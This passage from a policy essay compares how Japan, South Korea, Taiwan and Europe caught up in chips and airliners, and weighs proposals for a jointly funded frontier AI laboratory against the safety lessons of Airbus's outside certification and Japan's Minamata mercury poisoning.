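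General-purpose computers overtook the specialized machines of Japan's Fifth Generation project because the general-purpose ones had far more buyers. Intel and the workstation maker Sun could spread the cost of a new processor over a large and growing market, then spend the proceeds on the next one. Suppose a specialized machine is designed to run ten times as fast as a standard one and takes four years to build. If standard machines double in speed every 18 months, they are more than six times faster by the time the specialized one is ready, and they overtake it a year later. The project's software also ran properly only on its own hardware, and in 1993 its researchers began a two-year follow-up to move the software to ordinary Unix computers.

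The bet was partly right. Parallel processors became the standard hardware for AI about 20 years later, but they were graphics chips that Nvidia had developed for video games, and they ran neural networks, which learn from data instead of following written rules. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* also credits the project with training a generation of Japanese researchers in fields the country had neglected.

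The Fifth Generation cost less than the chip project, so a lack of money does not explain the different results. The chip engineers had an American product to match and buyers who could test their work, while nobody could say what a good Fifth Generation computer would be used for. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* (1989), the newsletter editor Chris Mead argued that Japan's government was used to helping firms catch up and would naturally make mistakes when it tried to lead. The government also paid the Fifth Generation's entire research budget. If the computer makers had been paying 60%, they would probably have pushed for a change of direction or left.

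### Samsung's memory chips

Samsung had made simple chips since the 1970s. When its founder, Lee Byung-chul, decided to make DRAM in the early 1980s, the South Korean government was cutting back after its heavy-industry drive and did not want another huge investment. Shin quotes a confidential report by the state's Korea Development Institute, which said a country needed a population of over 100 million, an income of more than $10,000 per person and a home market that bought half the output to support a chip industry. South Korea met none of these conditions. One senior official privately predicted that DRAM would be the founder's first business failure.

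Samsung bought its first chip designs from abroad. Joo Dae-young (2019), in a South Korean journal of semiconductor and display technology, lists agreements with the American firm Micron and Japan's Sharp in 1983 and with Intel in 1985. Micron, a small firm that needed cash, supplied the design of the 64K chip. According to Moon's *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle*, Samsung built its factory in six months, when the usual time was two to three years, and cut its lag behind the United States and Japan from ten years to four by developing the 64K chip in 1983. By the end of 1984, Samsung and its domestic rivals Hyundai and Goldstar (now LG) had invested about ₩454 billion in chips, or roughly $550 million.

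Samsung's chips reached the market in 1984, shortly before prices collapsed. Competitors accused Japanese firms of selling below cost to drive out newcomers. The economist Keun Lee reports that Samsung's memory business lost money for seven years while other companies in the group covered the losses.

The United States then accidentally helped Samsung. In 1986 it made Japan sign an agreement meant to protect American chipmakers from cheap Japanese exports, and the agreement in effect set a minimum price for DRAM. Prices of 256K chips, which would normally have kept falling steeply, rose slightly over the next three years. Japanese firms earned an estimated $3 billion to $4 billion extra, and Samsung had time to recover some of its investment.

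Samsung invested more than the leaders did. Between 1987 and 1992 its chip division spent 39.8% of revenue on plant and equipment, against an industry average of 20.5%. From 1988 to 1991 it put an average of $396 million a year into DRAM, 2.3 times as much as Toshiba, the biggest Japanese investor. It also took risks that the leaders avoided. Samsung was among the first to make chips from 8-inch silicon wafers when most chipmakers used 6-inch ones. The equipment cost 1.4 times as much per wafer but produced 1.8 times as much, so each dollar invested would have bought 29% more output. Because of a recession, suppliers gave Samsung discounts that brought the cost down to 1.2 times, which raised the gain to 50%.

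Chipmakers also gambled on how to fit more memory cells onto a chip. Toshiba and NEC dug trenches into the silicon, while Samsung chose in 1987 to stack the cells upwards. Trenches proved hard to make reliably, and both Japanese firms had to switch methods partway through. Samsung was the first to mass-produce the 16M chip, in 1991, and became the largest DRAM maker in 1992 and the largest maker of all memory chips in 1993.

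The state played a smaller part. It ran a joint research project with the chipmakers that finished a 4M chip design in February 1989, a year behind Japan and the United States, according to *Jump to becoming*, a history by ETRI, the state electronics institute that worked on the project. Samsung did not need export targets, because South Korea had almost no computer industry to sell to and exported about 90% of its chips even in 1989.

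Japan's government responded to the slump of the 1990s by repeating what had worked before. *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan* (Fujimura, 2009) describes "an armada of projects" modelled on the 1976 association. The projects did not restore Japan's lead. NEC and Hitachi merged their DRAM businesses in 2000, and Micron bought the combined company in 2013.

South Korea's chip plants also raised a safety question, though only after the country had caught up. Workers at Samsung's factories fell ill with leukaemia and other cancers. After one of them, Hwang Yu-mi, died in 2007, a campaign began that won an apology and compensation from the company in 2018. That year a government committee found that safety reports on the plants contained "national core technology", which helped Samsung resist releasing them. By then officials were protecting a lead, so governments may give that as a reason for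 putting an industry ahead of safety, as well as the need to catch up.

### Taiwan and the contract factory

Taiwan's government took more of the initiative. In 1973 it founded the Industrial Technology Research Institute, or ITRI, and in 1976 ITRI licensed a chip-making process from RCA, an American electronics company that was leaving the chip business. The process was already out of date, but RCA trained several dozen Taiwanese engineers, who ran a pilot plant when they came home. Cherif and colleagues describe how ITRI gave its technology to new private firms for free. ITRI's funding came through the executive rather than the legislature, so politicians had fewer chances to direct it to their supporters. Many in the ruling party thought the effort wasteful, but it survived because Chiang Ching-kuo, the premier and later president, protected it.

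In 1987 Taiwan's government set up TSMC under Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments. The government provided about half of the capital and the Dutch company Philips about a quarter, while private Taiwanese investors had to be pressed to contribute. TSMC began about two generations behind the leaders and only manufactured chips that other companies had designed. This suited the new American firms that wanted to sell chips without building factories, which later included Nvidia. Because TSMC did not compete with its customers, it could earn money for decades while its technology was second best. Taiwan's attempt to compete in memory did less well. Vanguard, a DRAM maker that ITRI spun off in 1994, gave up memory in the early 2000s and became a contract manufacturer too.

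| Place | Year | Step | Position against the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1976 | Joint chip project begins | About 3 years behind |
| Japan | 1979 | First 64K chip | Level |
| Japan | 1981 | Largest share of the 64K market | Ahead |
| South Korea | 1983 | Samsung's 64K chip | About 4 years behind |
| South Korea | 1989 | Joint 4M chip | About 1 year behind |
| South Korea | 1991 | First mass production of 16M chips | Ahead |
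| Taiwan | 1976 | RCA licence | Several years behind |
| Taiwan | 1987 | TSMC founded | About two generations behind |
| Taiwan | 2015 | TSMC's first chips with upright, fin-shaped transistors | About 3 years behind Intel |
| Taiwan | 2018 | TSMC's 7-nanometre chips | About a year ahead of Intel |

Samsung took eight years from its first 64K chip to lead in production. Japan drew level three years after its joint project began, but that was 17 years after its first state computer project, in 1962. TSMC took 31 years. The fastest of these efforts relied on firms that already knew how to mass-produce electronics.

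### Keun Lee's argument and windows of opportunity

Keun Lee thinks the rapid change in chip technology helped the latecomers. He measures the pace of change by the cycle time of technology, the average age of the patents that new patents cite. If a patent granted in 2000 cites patents from 1992, 1994 and 1996, their average age is six years. If the average for all patents that year is eight, the relative cycle time is 0.75. A figure below 1 means knowledge in the field goes out of date faster than usual. In such fields the incumbents' experience and old patents are worth less, so a capable newcomer pays fewer royalties and starts less far behind. South Korea's figure fell from about 1.05 in the mid-1980s to about 0.78 around 2000, and so did Taiwan's, while both were catching up fastest. China's fell about ten years later, while Brazil's stayed high.

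The causation could run the other way. South Korean firms took out many of their patents in chips and electronics, so the falling average may partly reflect Samsung's success rather than explain it. Fast turnover also did not help Brazil's computer makers or Japan's Fifth Generation project. Microprocessors changed as quickly as memory, yet Intel led that market for more than four decades. Samsung led the memory market for at least 20 years after 1993, even though new generations kept coming.

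A related theory also considers what leaders do. Carlota Perez and Luc Soete described in 1988 the "windows of opportunity" that open when technology changes, and Lee and Franco Malerba later added changes in demand and in government policy. The change of wafer size opened a technological window for Samsung, and the 1986 agreement opened a policy one. A new kind of customer opened a demand window for TSMC. Almost any favourable event looks like a window in hindsight, which limits the theory's use to governments that must recognise one before deciding where to spend.

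But the theory does explain why the lead in memory stopped changing hands. Leaders had often left room for newcomers by hesitating. Japanese firms, for example, were moving money into custom chips, which promised better profits, as Samsung arrived. Samsung did not hesitate once it led. It tested 12-inch wafers two to four years before its competitors, raised its spending in 1998 when they were cutting theirs, and developed three generations of chip at nearly the same time. Between 1993 and 2000 it invested 4.7 times as much in DRAM as the average of the four main Japanese producers.

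### Which conditions AI shares

Several conditions that helped the chip latecomers are present in AI. Models go out of date within months. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, though the leading American companies now publish much less about their methods. Makers of open-weight models give them away, whereas Samsung and ITRI had to license chip technology. Engineers also take their expertise to new companies. Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, much as Taiwan drew on engineers who had trained in the United States. But Cherif and colleagues note that for two decades most of the students Taiwan sent abroad did not return, and AI companies in California can pay far more than a national laboratory.

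Memory chips were a standard product. A computer maker could replace one firm's 64K chip with another's and compare their error rates, so a latecomer could win customers by making the same product better and more cheaply. AI models are also easy to swap, but buyers of frontier models pay for abilities that other models lack. Where price matters more than ability, a newcomer would have to compete with free Chinese models.

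Spending is a bigger obstacle. Japanese firms overtook American firms that had cut back after the 1973 oil shock, and Samsung overtook Japanese firms that were focused elsewhere. Five American technology companies plan to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, an average of more than $140 billion each. To outspend one of them by the same proportion as Samsung outspent Toshiba, a middle power would need more than $320 billion a year, well over half of South Korea's government budget. Much of the American money pays for cloud services unrelated to frontier models, so a middle power would need less than that, but still far more than any national programme provides.

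Samsung could also buy the machines it needed. In 1989 South Korea's chipmakers imported 97% of their equipment, from suppliers that were glad to sell it. Today's middle powers, by contrast, have to buy their chips from a country that can refuse to sell them.

TSMC did not have to race the leaders, because it offered a service they did not want to provide. The June 2026 cut-off may have created a similar market for firms that run and adapt models for customers who fear losing access to American ones. These firms would not need a frontier model, though their revenue might pay for better models over time, as contract manufacturing paid for TSMC's advances. The leaders now depend on Taiwan. Buzna (2026), in *From strategic upgrading to sovereign AI*, reports that Taiwan makes more than 90% of the world's advanced chips, and that its 2024 plan for "AI sovereignty" set aside $3 billion over three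 years for data centres and computing.

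## Airbus and the proposals for a shared AI laboratory

In the 1960s no European manufacturer could sell enough airliners at home to pay for developing a large one, while American companies had military orders and a huge domestic market. All the European manufacturers together built 13% of large passenger aircraft, according to American Compass' *How European bureaucrats built the business that beat Boeing*. France, West Germany and Britain therefore pooled their money to create Airbus. People who want middle powers to build a frontier model together usually cite Airbus and CERN, the jointly funded European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

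### How the governments shared Airbus

The three governments set up a working group in 1965 and agreed two years later to pay the whole cost of developing a wide-body jet, the A300. *How Airbus took off* (Works in Progress, 2025) recounts that the programme's head, Roger Béteille, asked airlines what they would buy and cut the plane from 300 seats to about 250. The smaller plane could use a cheaper American engine instead of one from Rolls-Royce, and Britain withdrew. The project survived because Hawker Siddeley, the British firm designing the wings, stayed on as a contractor.

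Airbus Industrie, the consortium formed in 1970, ran design, purchasing and sales but owned no factories. French firms made the cockpit and controls, German firms made most of the fuselage, Hawker Siddeley made the wings, and a Spanish firm made the horizontal tail. Britain rejoined in 1979 with a 20% stake, leaving the French and German partners with 37.9% each and the Spanish partner with 4.2%.

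The governments paid mainly through launch aid, a loan that the manufacturer repays from sales. Suppose a government lends $600 million towards a new plane and collects $2 million on each one sold. It recovers the loan, before interest, after 300 sales. If only 100 sell, it loses $400 million and the manufacturer owes nothing more. A study by American Compass (2023), a think tank that favours industrial policy, puts total launch aid at more than $22 billion by 2018. Governments helped in other ways too. Klepper, an economist at the Kiel Institute, described a German guarantee against a weak dollar that was due to pay the German partner about DM 240 million in 1990 alone.

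The A300 entered service in 1974, just after the oil shock, and few airlines wanted it except state-owned ones. In 1977 Airbus leased four to the American carrier Eastern Airlines for one dollar. Eastern liked their fuel economy and ordered 23 the next year. The narrow-body A320 followed in 1988 with digital controls that Boeing's airliners lacked. American Compass dates Airbus's first operating profit to 1990, while Works in Progress puts profitability in the mid-1990s. Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, 33 years after the consortium began.

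Dividing the work by country caused problems. In 2006 Airbus found that wiring made in Hamburg did not fit the A380, its largest plane, partly because German and French engineers used different versions of the same design software. The repairs delayed the plane by about two years, and Airbus never came close to recovering the $25 billion it spent on development.

### Whether it paid

Damien Neven and Paul Seabright simulated the airliner market with and without Airbus in 1995. Ten years later, Seabright summarised the result in *National and European Champions*. The governments that funded Airbus were likely to earn a comfortable return, but mostly at the expense of profits Boeing would otherwise have made. Passengers and airlines gained only a little. Competition from Airbus pushed prices down, but splitting the market pushed costs up, because each plane gets cheaper to build as a factory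 builds more of them. If the cost of a plane falls by a fifth every time total output doubles, a manufacturer that builds 400 planes instead of 800 pays 25% more to build its last one. Airbus also weakened McDonnell Douglas, the other American manufacturer.

The simulation supports Airbus as a European investment but gives little reason to think such projects benefit the world. It also predates the A380. Seabright thought aircraft were unusually well suited to state funding because a newcomer mainly needs commitment, and governments find it hard to stop paying. He saw no evidence that politicians are worse than private investors at choosing projects, but thought they were much worse at ending projects that fail.

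### The dispute with the United States

A 1992 agreement between Washington and Brussels capped launch aid at a third of a plane's development cost. The United States withdrew from it in 2004 and took the EU to the World Trade Organization, and the EU brought a parallel case over American support for Boeing. According to Air Freight News, the WTO authorised American tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods in 2019 and European tariffs on $4 billion of American goods a year later. In June 2021, both sides suspended the tariffs for five years.

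In June 2026 the EU extended its suspension indefinitely, according to the Ukrainian agency UNN (2026). The same month the European Investment Bank, which the EU's member states own, announced a record €3 billion loan for Airbus research. In October the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, complained that the EU had sent him no details and said the loan put the truce at risk (Naharnet, *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk*, 2026). The EU replied that it remained committed to the 2021 deal. The US was still objecting 56 years after Airbus began, but it did not impose tariffs until Airbus had caught up.

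### Why other joint projects failed

European governments backed several other joint projects during and after this period. France and Britain spent about £16 billion in today's money on Concorde, a supersonic airliner that almost no airline could run at a profit. Unidata, an alliance that French, Dutch and German computer makers formed in 1973 to compete with IBM, broke up within two years because each member pushed its own designs. Quaero, a Franco-German search engine begun in 2005, split along national lines and ended in 2013.

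Airbus had stronger central management than Unidata or Quaero, and it asked its customers what they wanted, which Concorde's engineers had not done. The industry also helped, because there are few airlines and they want much the same thing, which is to carry a given number of people a given distance safely on as little fuel as possible. A successful airliner also sells for decades, so governments could wait to get their money back. The A320 family is still in production 38 years after it entered service.

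Airbus's rivals also made mistakes. Lockheed left the airliner business after losing billions of dollars on one model. Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, and Works in Progress blames the merger for managers putting cost-cutting ahead of engineering.

Airbus also had to satisfy regulators who had no stake in it. French and German officials certified the A300 while their governments were paying for it, but Airbus could not sell the plane to American airlines until the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved it too. The FAA had no reason to go easy on a competitor of Boeing. Its certification was an outside check on safety, as export targets were on prices in South Korea, and no European ministry could waive it to help the project.

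With Boeing's 737 MAX, by contrast, the established leader's safety standards slipped under pressure from a rival that had caught up. Boeing launched the plane in 2011 to compete with a more efficient version of Airbus's A320, and the FAA left much of the certification work to Boeing's own staff. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with Airbus had led Boeing to cut corners.

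### Leicht's $500 billion estimate

Days after the June 2026 cut-off, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, estimated that an AI project of this kind would cost roughly $500 billion over four years (*The Moonshot*, 2026). He says his figures could be well off but thinks the order of magnitude is right.

| Item | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
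| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, in secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Rented and requisitioned computing until those centres open | 25 |
| Electricity, grid improvements and power plants | 13 |
| About 3,000 staff, many hired from American AI companies | 65 |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents for 18 months | 3 |
| Buying out about half of the coalition's existing AI companies | 25 |
| Subsidies and payments to limit opposition at home | 80 |
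| Total | 486–511 |

The staff would cost so much because the project could not offer shares that might rise sharply in value. It would have to match American pay in cash and compensate people for the shares they gave up. Leicht argues that hiring these people is also the main way to obtain methods that the leading companies no longer publish.

He thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely members and that Britain, Japan and South Korea would probably not risk their ties with Washington by joining. The laboratory would be a government-owned company with strong founders. He calls this an "Airbus model", though the governments behind Airbus mostly lent money to private or state-owned partners and did not own the consortium directly. A member that left early would lose its stake.

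Leicht expects the project to have a frontier model about two years after launch. No latecomer in the chip industry caught up that quickly, but Elon Musk's company xAI came close, starting in 2023 and releasing a model near the frontier in early 2025. xAI has since fallen back, and Leicht notes that it now rents computing to Anthropic. The early part of his timetable is therefore plausible for a project with enough money and chips, but staying at the frontier may be harder than reaching it.

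Leicht himself writes that "none of this will happen". In an interview with Reed (2026), he said that probably no treasury would pay its share, because the project has no clear customers and American pressure or domestic opposition could stop it. He expected the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, which would put it near $600 billion by December 2026. He would rather see allies trade data centre capacity for access to American models and make themselves indispensable in industries that AI needs. *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, urges middle powers to concentrate on adopting AI well and warns against waiting for "a sovereign solution that never arrives".

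Leicht also rejects a cheaper project that would settle for staying a few months behind the frontier. If Washington blocks access to the best models, he argues, a second-best model is no help, and if it doesn't, importing the best ones is cheaper. This argument doesn't cover a wider cut-off that included older American models, in which case a trailing domestic model would still give some protection. Leicht concedes that projects behind the frontier have some uses, but thinks ordinary industrial policy can support them.

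### A "CERN for AI" and other public laboratories

A group including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio made a more optimistic case before the cut-off. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, argue that middle powers can reach the frontier by pooling computing, researchers and data. They project costs from past growth:

cost of the leading training run = $0.48 billion × 2.4^(years after 2025)

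This gives about $6.6 billion for one run in 2028. If the price of a leading computing cluster grows 1.9-fold a year from $3 billion, it reaches about $20.6 billion. Leicht's total also covers four years of experiments, staff and politics, so the two estimates conflict less than they appear to. The remaining disagreement is about how much computing the project needs. *A Blueprint* relies on five planned EU computing centres with about 500,000 chips in total, a sixth of Leicht's 3 million, and on cleverer methods to make up some of the difference.

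It also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The 87 include researchers from those countries who now work in California, so the figure shows how many people the project could try to recruit but gives little indication of how many would join.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a laboratory closer to the original CERN, with one research hub and up to five computing sites. It estimated the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years and suggested a legal form that the EU already uses for joint research. European Commission officials have applied CERN's name to a much smaller project. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* describes a virtual institute that helps scientists use AI, starting with €100 million,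 about a three-hundredth of the think tank's estimate. In the trade publication Science Business, *The European Commission is playing with words* accused the Commission of borrowing CERN's name and diluting its meaning.

France, Germany and the Commission are also planning a non-profit frontier laboratory. In *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in January that it was due to launch in late March. In February, Bertuzzi reported that its funding, location and leadership were still undecided. In June, Leicht listed it among good ideas that the Commission had watered down. The Commission has separately opened a competition to fund one project that would train a frontier model.

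Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, has the most disciplined scheme. In May it launched a €125 million programme open to teams across Europe. Its call, *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?*, offers up to ten teams as much as €25 million each in stages. SPRIND will drop some teams after every round, and after two years it will help up to three of those remaining each raise as much as €1 billion. The agency commits to these cuts before it has a favourite, which addresses Seabright's worry about ending failed projects. But even three laboratories with €1 billion each would together have less than 1% of Leicht's budget.

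### Carney's alliances and the Cohere merger

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, has argued since early 2026 that middle powers should form different coalitions for different problems. For AI, the main result so far is a Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany. The Canadian government says the alliance aims to "strengthen sovereign AI capacity and reduce strategic technology dependencies" (Claw Times, 2026). Claw Times describes the merger of two AI companies, Toronto's Cohere and Heidelberg's Aleph Alpha, as the alliance's first major corporate result. In *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI*, McElroy (2026) linked Carney's return to Europe in mid-September to the search for a way around American control.

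Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced their merger in April and signed it on 16 September, but regulators still have to approve it. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the combined firm will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. Reports value it at about $20 billion, more than 80 times Cohere's annual recurring revenue of $240 million. Schwarz Group, the German owner of the Lidl supermarkets, will invest €500 million and supply computing. ServerNews' *Cohere и Aleph Alpha договорились о слиянии* (2026) cites reports that a consortium backed by the Canadian government may add $3 billion.

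The merger is less of a joint effort to catch up than the governments' support suggests. The Logic reports that Aleph Alpha stopped developing its own foundation models in mid-2024 and that its shareholders will receive 10% of the new company. Cohere had raised about $1.6 billion in total before the merger. Leicht says Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent a single cluster, so Cohere's total would cover about five and a half weeks of that rent. Cohere sells models that governments and companies can run on their own machines, and that business can succeed without reaching the frontier.

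### Comparing the proposals with Airbus

| Project | Cost | Who decides | Who would control the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Over $22 billion in launch aid by 2018 | Central management, with governments approving each loan | Partner companies, in fixed shares |
| Leicht's project | About $500 billion over four years | Founders, with a senior official from each member as go-between | Member governments, as owners |
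| *A Blueprint* | No total; one leading cluster about $21 billion in 2028 | Appointed leaders under member states' oversight | Members, through licences |
| CERN for AI | €30–35 billion in the first three years | An EU body with tiers of membership | Participating governments and businesses |
| Cohere and Aleph Alpha | €500 million from Schwarz Group | Company management | Shareholders, 90% of them Cohere's |

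Leicht's project would need $125 billion a year, more than five times the total launch aid Airbus received over half a century, before adjusting for inflation. The members could afford it, since it is about 0.5% of the combined GDP of the EU, Canada and Australia, and Germany alone approved a €500 billion infrastructure fund in 2025, to spend over 12 years. But their treasuries would have to commit the money before anyone had shown that the project would work, whereas Airbus's governments could decide plane by plane.

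Delay would set back an AI project far more than it set back Airbus. Three years passed between the 1967 agreement and the consortium's founding, and airliners changed little in that time. At the growth rate in *A Blueprint*, the leading training run would cost about 14 times as much after three years. Cohere and Aleph Alpha, which needed only their own shareholders' agreement, took five months to go from announcement to signature.

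Shared control protects members from each other only if the rules hold in an emergency. An Airbus partner that fell out with the others still had its factory and its skills. A member of an AI project might pay for a model that runs on computers in another country, so it would need a copy of the weights or a guarantee of access that a future government could not easily cancel. *A Blueprint* leaves the founders to settle this.

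Airbus depended on American technology too, and Washington used this as leverage. In 1972 it refused to let General Electric share an engine design with the French company Snecma. After Richard Nixon and the French president, Georges Pompidou, discussed the matter in 1973, Washington allowed the venture on condition that GE built the engine's core in the United States. The resulting engine later powered many A320s. American suppliers also had a reason to want Airbus to continue, because they earned money from every plane sold and accounted for about a third of the A300's value.

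Nvidia could play a similar part, since Leicht expects it to welcome a large new customer. But he doubts that a government willing to restrict a frontier model would let 3 million chips go to a project designed to copy it. He suggests that the coalition threaten to withhold machines and materials that American chip production needs. The threat would be strongest with South Korea's memory chips and Japan's materials, but he expects both countries to stay out. The coalition would then have mainly ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Airbus dispute took 15 years to go from a complaint to tariffs, while the June 2026 order took effect the same day.

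### What the proposals contain on safety

Leicht's plan has almost no safety terms. Each government's representatives would warn the company when it came close to breaking an essential policy, and warn governments when they came close to slowing the project down. He argues that a state-backed laboratory would have less reason to build addictive or socially harmful products. That may be true of consumer products, but a government that had staked its reputation on catching up would have a strong reason to excuse a failed safety test.

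*A Blueprint* discusses safety at greater length. It calls for a commitment to responsible development, partly to attract researchers who dislike how the leading companies operate, and identifies a market for reliable models in regulated industries. It specifies no tests and no level of risk at which training would stop. The Centre for Future Generations treats making frontier AI safe as an unsolved scientific problem that the laboratory should work on. The "governance safeguards" that Cohere (2026) advertises for its merger concern digital sovereignty.

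In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes an American-led project with allies. Safety requirements would come from outside the project, through national regulation and international bodies modelled on those for nuclear energy. States would join to get advanced chips. A member that broke the rules could lose its supply, which gives the rules some force but also leaves the allies dependent on the United States.

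None of the plans for a laboratory independent of the United States includes anything like the foreign certification that Airbus needed. Britain could provide such certification if it stayed out of the coalition, as Leicht expects. Its AI Security Institute already tests frontier models and would have no financial stake in the project. But unlike the FAA, which could keep an unapproved airliner out of the American market, the institute has no power to block a model, so Britain would first have to make passing its tests a condition of sale.

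## Japan's pollution laws during its years of fastest growth

In the 1950s MITI, the ministry steering Japan's economic catch-up, also supervised the country's chemical factories. Chemical makers faced no check like the one on Airbus, which had to satisfy a regulator with no stake in its success before it could sell planes to American airlines. One South Korean ministry later both promoted and regulated nuclear power in much the same way. Japan's economy grew by 10.8% a year in the 1960s, and parliament wrote the needs of industry into its pollution laws. It removed that wording in 1970, while the boom was still under way.

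### Mercury at Minamata

The chemical company Chisso employed about a fifth of the workforce in Minamata, a town on the southern island of Kyushu, and paid half the local taxes. Its factory there used mercury to make acetaldehyde, an ingredient of plastics, and released the waste into the bay. By 1959 it also made 85% of Japan's octanol, another plastics ingredient, which the country had previously imported.

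The European Environment Agency's *Minamata disease* traces the outbreak from about 1953, when cats that ate fish from the bay began to stagger, convulse and die. On 1 May 1956 a doctor at Chisso's own hospital told the public health centre about several patients with an unknown brain disease, including two small sisters. By the end of August doctors had found 30 cases, 11 of them fatal. In November researchers at Kumamoto University reported that the victims had eaten fish contaminated by a heavy metal, and that the factory was the likely source.

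Officials could have banned the sale of the fish at that point. Shizuoka prefecture had used the Food Sanitation Act in 1950 to deal with poisonous shellfish, although nobody had identified the poison. In August 1957, Kumamoto prefecture asked the health ministry whether it could do the same. The ministry replied that the Act did not apply because there was no clear evidence that all the fish in the bay were poisonous, and fishing families went on eating their catch.

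In September 1958 Chisso moved its waste pipe from the bay to the mouth of a river, although its hospital director, Hajime Hosokawa, objected. Within months new patients appeared near the river, and cats began to die in villages farther along the coast.

On 22 July 1959 the Kumamoto researchers announced that the poison was mercury. In October Hosokawa gave a cat the disease by feeding it the factory's waste water. The company kept the result secret and stopped his experiments. A health ministry committee accepted the mercury finding in November, and the government then dissolved the committee. *Has Japan Learned the Lessons of Past Pollution Crises?* reports that the MITI minister, Hayato Ikeda, called the conclusion "premature". Ikeda became prime minister the next year and promised to double the national income within a decade.

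MITI argued publicly that nobody had fallen ill near other factories using the same process, and that Chisso used inorganic mercury while the victims had symptoms of poisoning by organic mercury, a different and more dangerous form. Both objections were reasonable. Kumamoto researchers did not answer the second until 1962, when they extracted methylmercury, an organic form, from the factory's sludge. But a Chisso researcher had shown in 1951 that the process created organic mercury, and the company did not tell the Kumamoto researchers. Banning the fish also did not require an answer.

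MITI officials gave another reason not to restrict waste water. According to the European Environment Agency, they pressed the Economic Planning Agency every week in the late 1950s, arguing that Japan could not achieve economic growth if a company as important as Chisso had to stop.

MITI ordered Chisso to return the waste pipe to the bay and install treatment equipment by the end of 1959. The equipment did not remove methylmercury, and mercury levels in local fish did not fall. That December Chisso also agreed to pay families ¥300,000 for each death, on condition that they gave up any further claim even if its waste later proved to be the cause.

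In 1965 doctors found the same disease in Niigata, on the other side of the country, downstream from a factory owned by Showa Denko, the second-largest acetaldehyde producer. This refuted MITI's argument about other factories. The government officially recognised the cause of both outbreaks on 26 September 1968. Chisso had stopped making acetaldehyde that May, because industry no longer needed the process.

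### What the delay cost

The government had certified 2,284 people around Minamata as victims by March 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Ceremony Held on 70th Anniv. Of Minamata Disease Recognition* (2026). In Niigata, it had certified 717 of the 2,767 people who had applied by April 2025, according to The Nation's *Ceremony marks 60 yrs since Niigata Minamata Disease recognition*. Tens of thousands more have symptoms but are not certified. *Minamata at 50* attributes this partly to stricter criteria that officials adopted in 1977 because they feared the cost of compensation. Courts are still hearing cases. The Fukuoka High Court rejected seven claimants in April 2026, as Pressenza (2026) reported, and in October a court in Osaka ordered Kumamoto to certify a 74-year-old man.

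No one can say how many of these people would have stayed healthy if the government had acted in 1957 or 1959, since many had already eaten contaminated fish for years. The later cases at the river mouth were clearly avoidable, and Niigata's outbreak might have been smaller if officials had inspected similar factories. Economists working with the Environment Agency estimated in 1991 that Chisso's pollution had cost an average of ¥12.6 billion a year in compensation, dredging and lost fishing, about a hundred times what controls would have cost. The comparison assumes that someone would have known which controls to install, which was less clear in 1959 than it was later.

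In 2004 Japan's Supreme Court held the state liable for failing to use its water pollution laws against Chisso's factory from the start of 1960. The Ministry of the Environment's *Fifty Years of Minamata Disease, Origin of Japan's Environmental Problems* accepts that the government should have recognised Chisso as the probable source of the pollution by about November 1959. It says policymakers probably held back out of concern for the local economy and national growth.

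### The harmony clause

Parliament passed the Basic Law for Environmental Pollution Control in 1967. It gave companies, the national government and local authorities a general duty to prevent pollution. Business groups and MITI had lobbied while the health ministry was drafting it, and the final text included a harmony clause, which required officials to balance protection of the living environment against economic development.

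The clause did not apply to human health. A steelworks owner whose smoke killed trees and blackened washing could argue that a filter would hold back industry, and officials had to take that into account, but the owner could not use this argument if the smoke gave residents asthma. But residents first had to show that the smoke had caused their asthma, and the government had taken 12 years to accept a cause for the disease at Minamata.

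Japan's Ministry of the Environment's *Quality of the Environment in Japan 1993* quotes similar wording about harmony with industry from the earlier laws on smoke and water quality. The 1967 clause put into a general law the way officials already made such decisions. It did not cause the failure at Minamata, which came first.

In July 1970 smog made dozens of pupils ill at a school in Tokyo. That November Prime Minister Eisaku Satō's government opened a special session of parliament on pollution, and parliament passed or revised 14 laws in under a month. The laws deleted the harmony clause, made it a crime to endanger public health through industrial waste, made polluters share the cost of public clean-up work, and confirmed that prefectures could set stricter limits than the national ones.

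Japan's Environment Agency opened in 1971 under a director who sat in the cabinet. A 1973 law created a fund to compensate people made ill by pollution, financed mainly by a charge on sulphur dioxide emissions. The OECD (1977) reported that officials had already recognised more than 35,000 victims. Investment in pollution control rose from 1.0% of national income in 1970 to 2.0% in 1975. Between 1968 and 1974 the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the air fell by 56%, while the country's use of fossil fuels roughly doubled.

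### What changed the policy

Between 1967 and 1969, victims of mercury poisoning, of cadmium poisoning on the Jintsu River and of asthma in the industrial city of Yokkaichi sued the companies responsible. They won all four main cases, but the first judgment came in 1971, after parliament had deleted the clause, so the rulings cannot have caused the repeal. The hearings did help to keep the diseases in the news. In 1970 Hosokawa, who was dying of cancer, testified from his hospital bed about the cat experiment that Chisso had kept secret.

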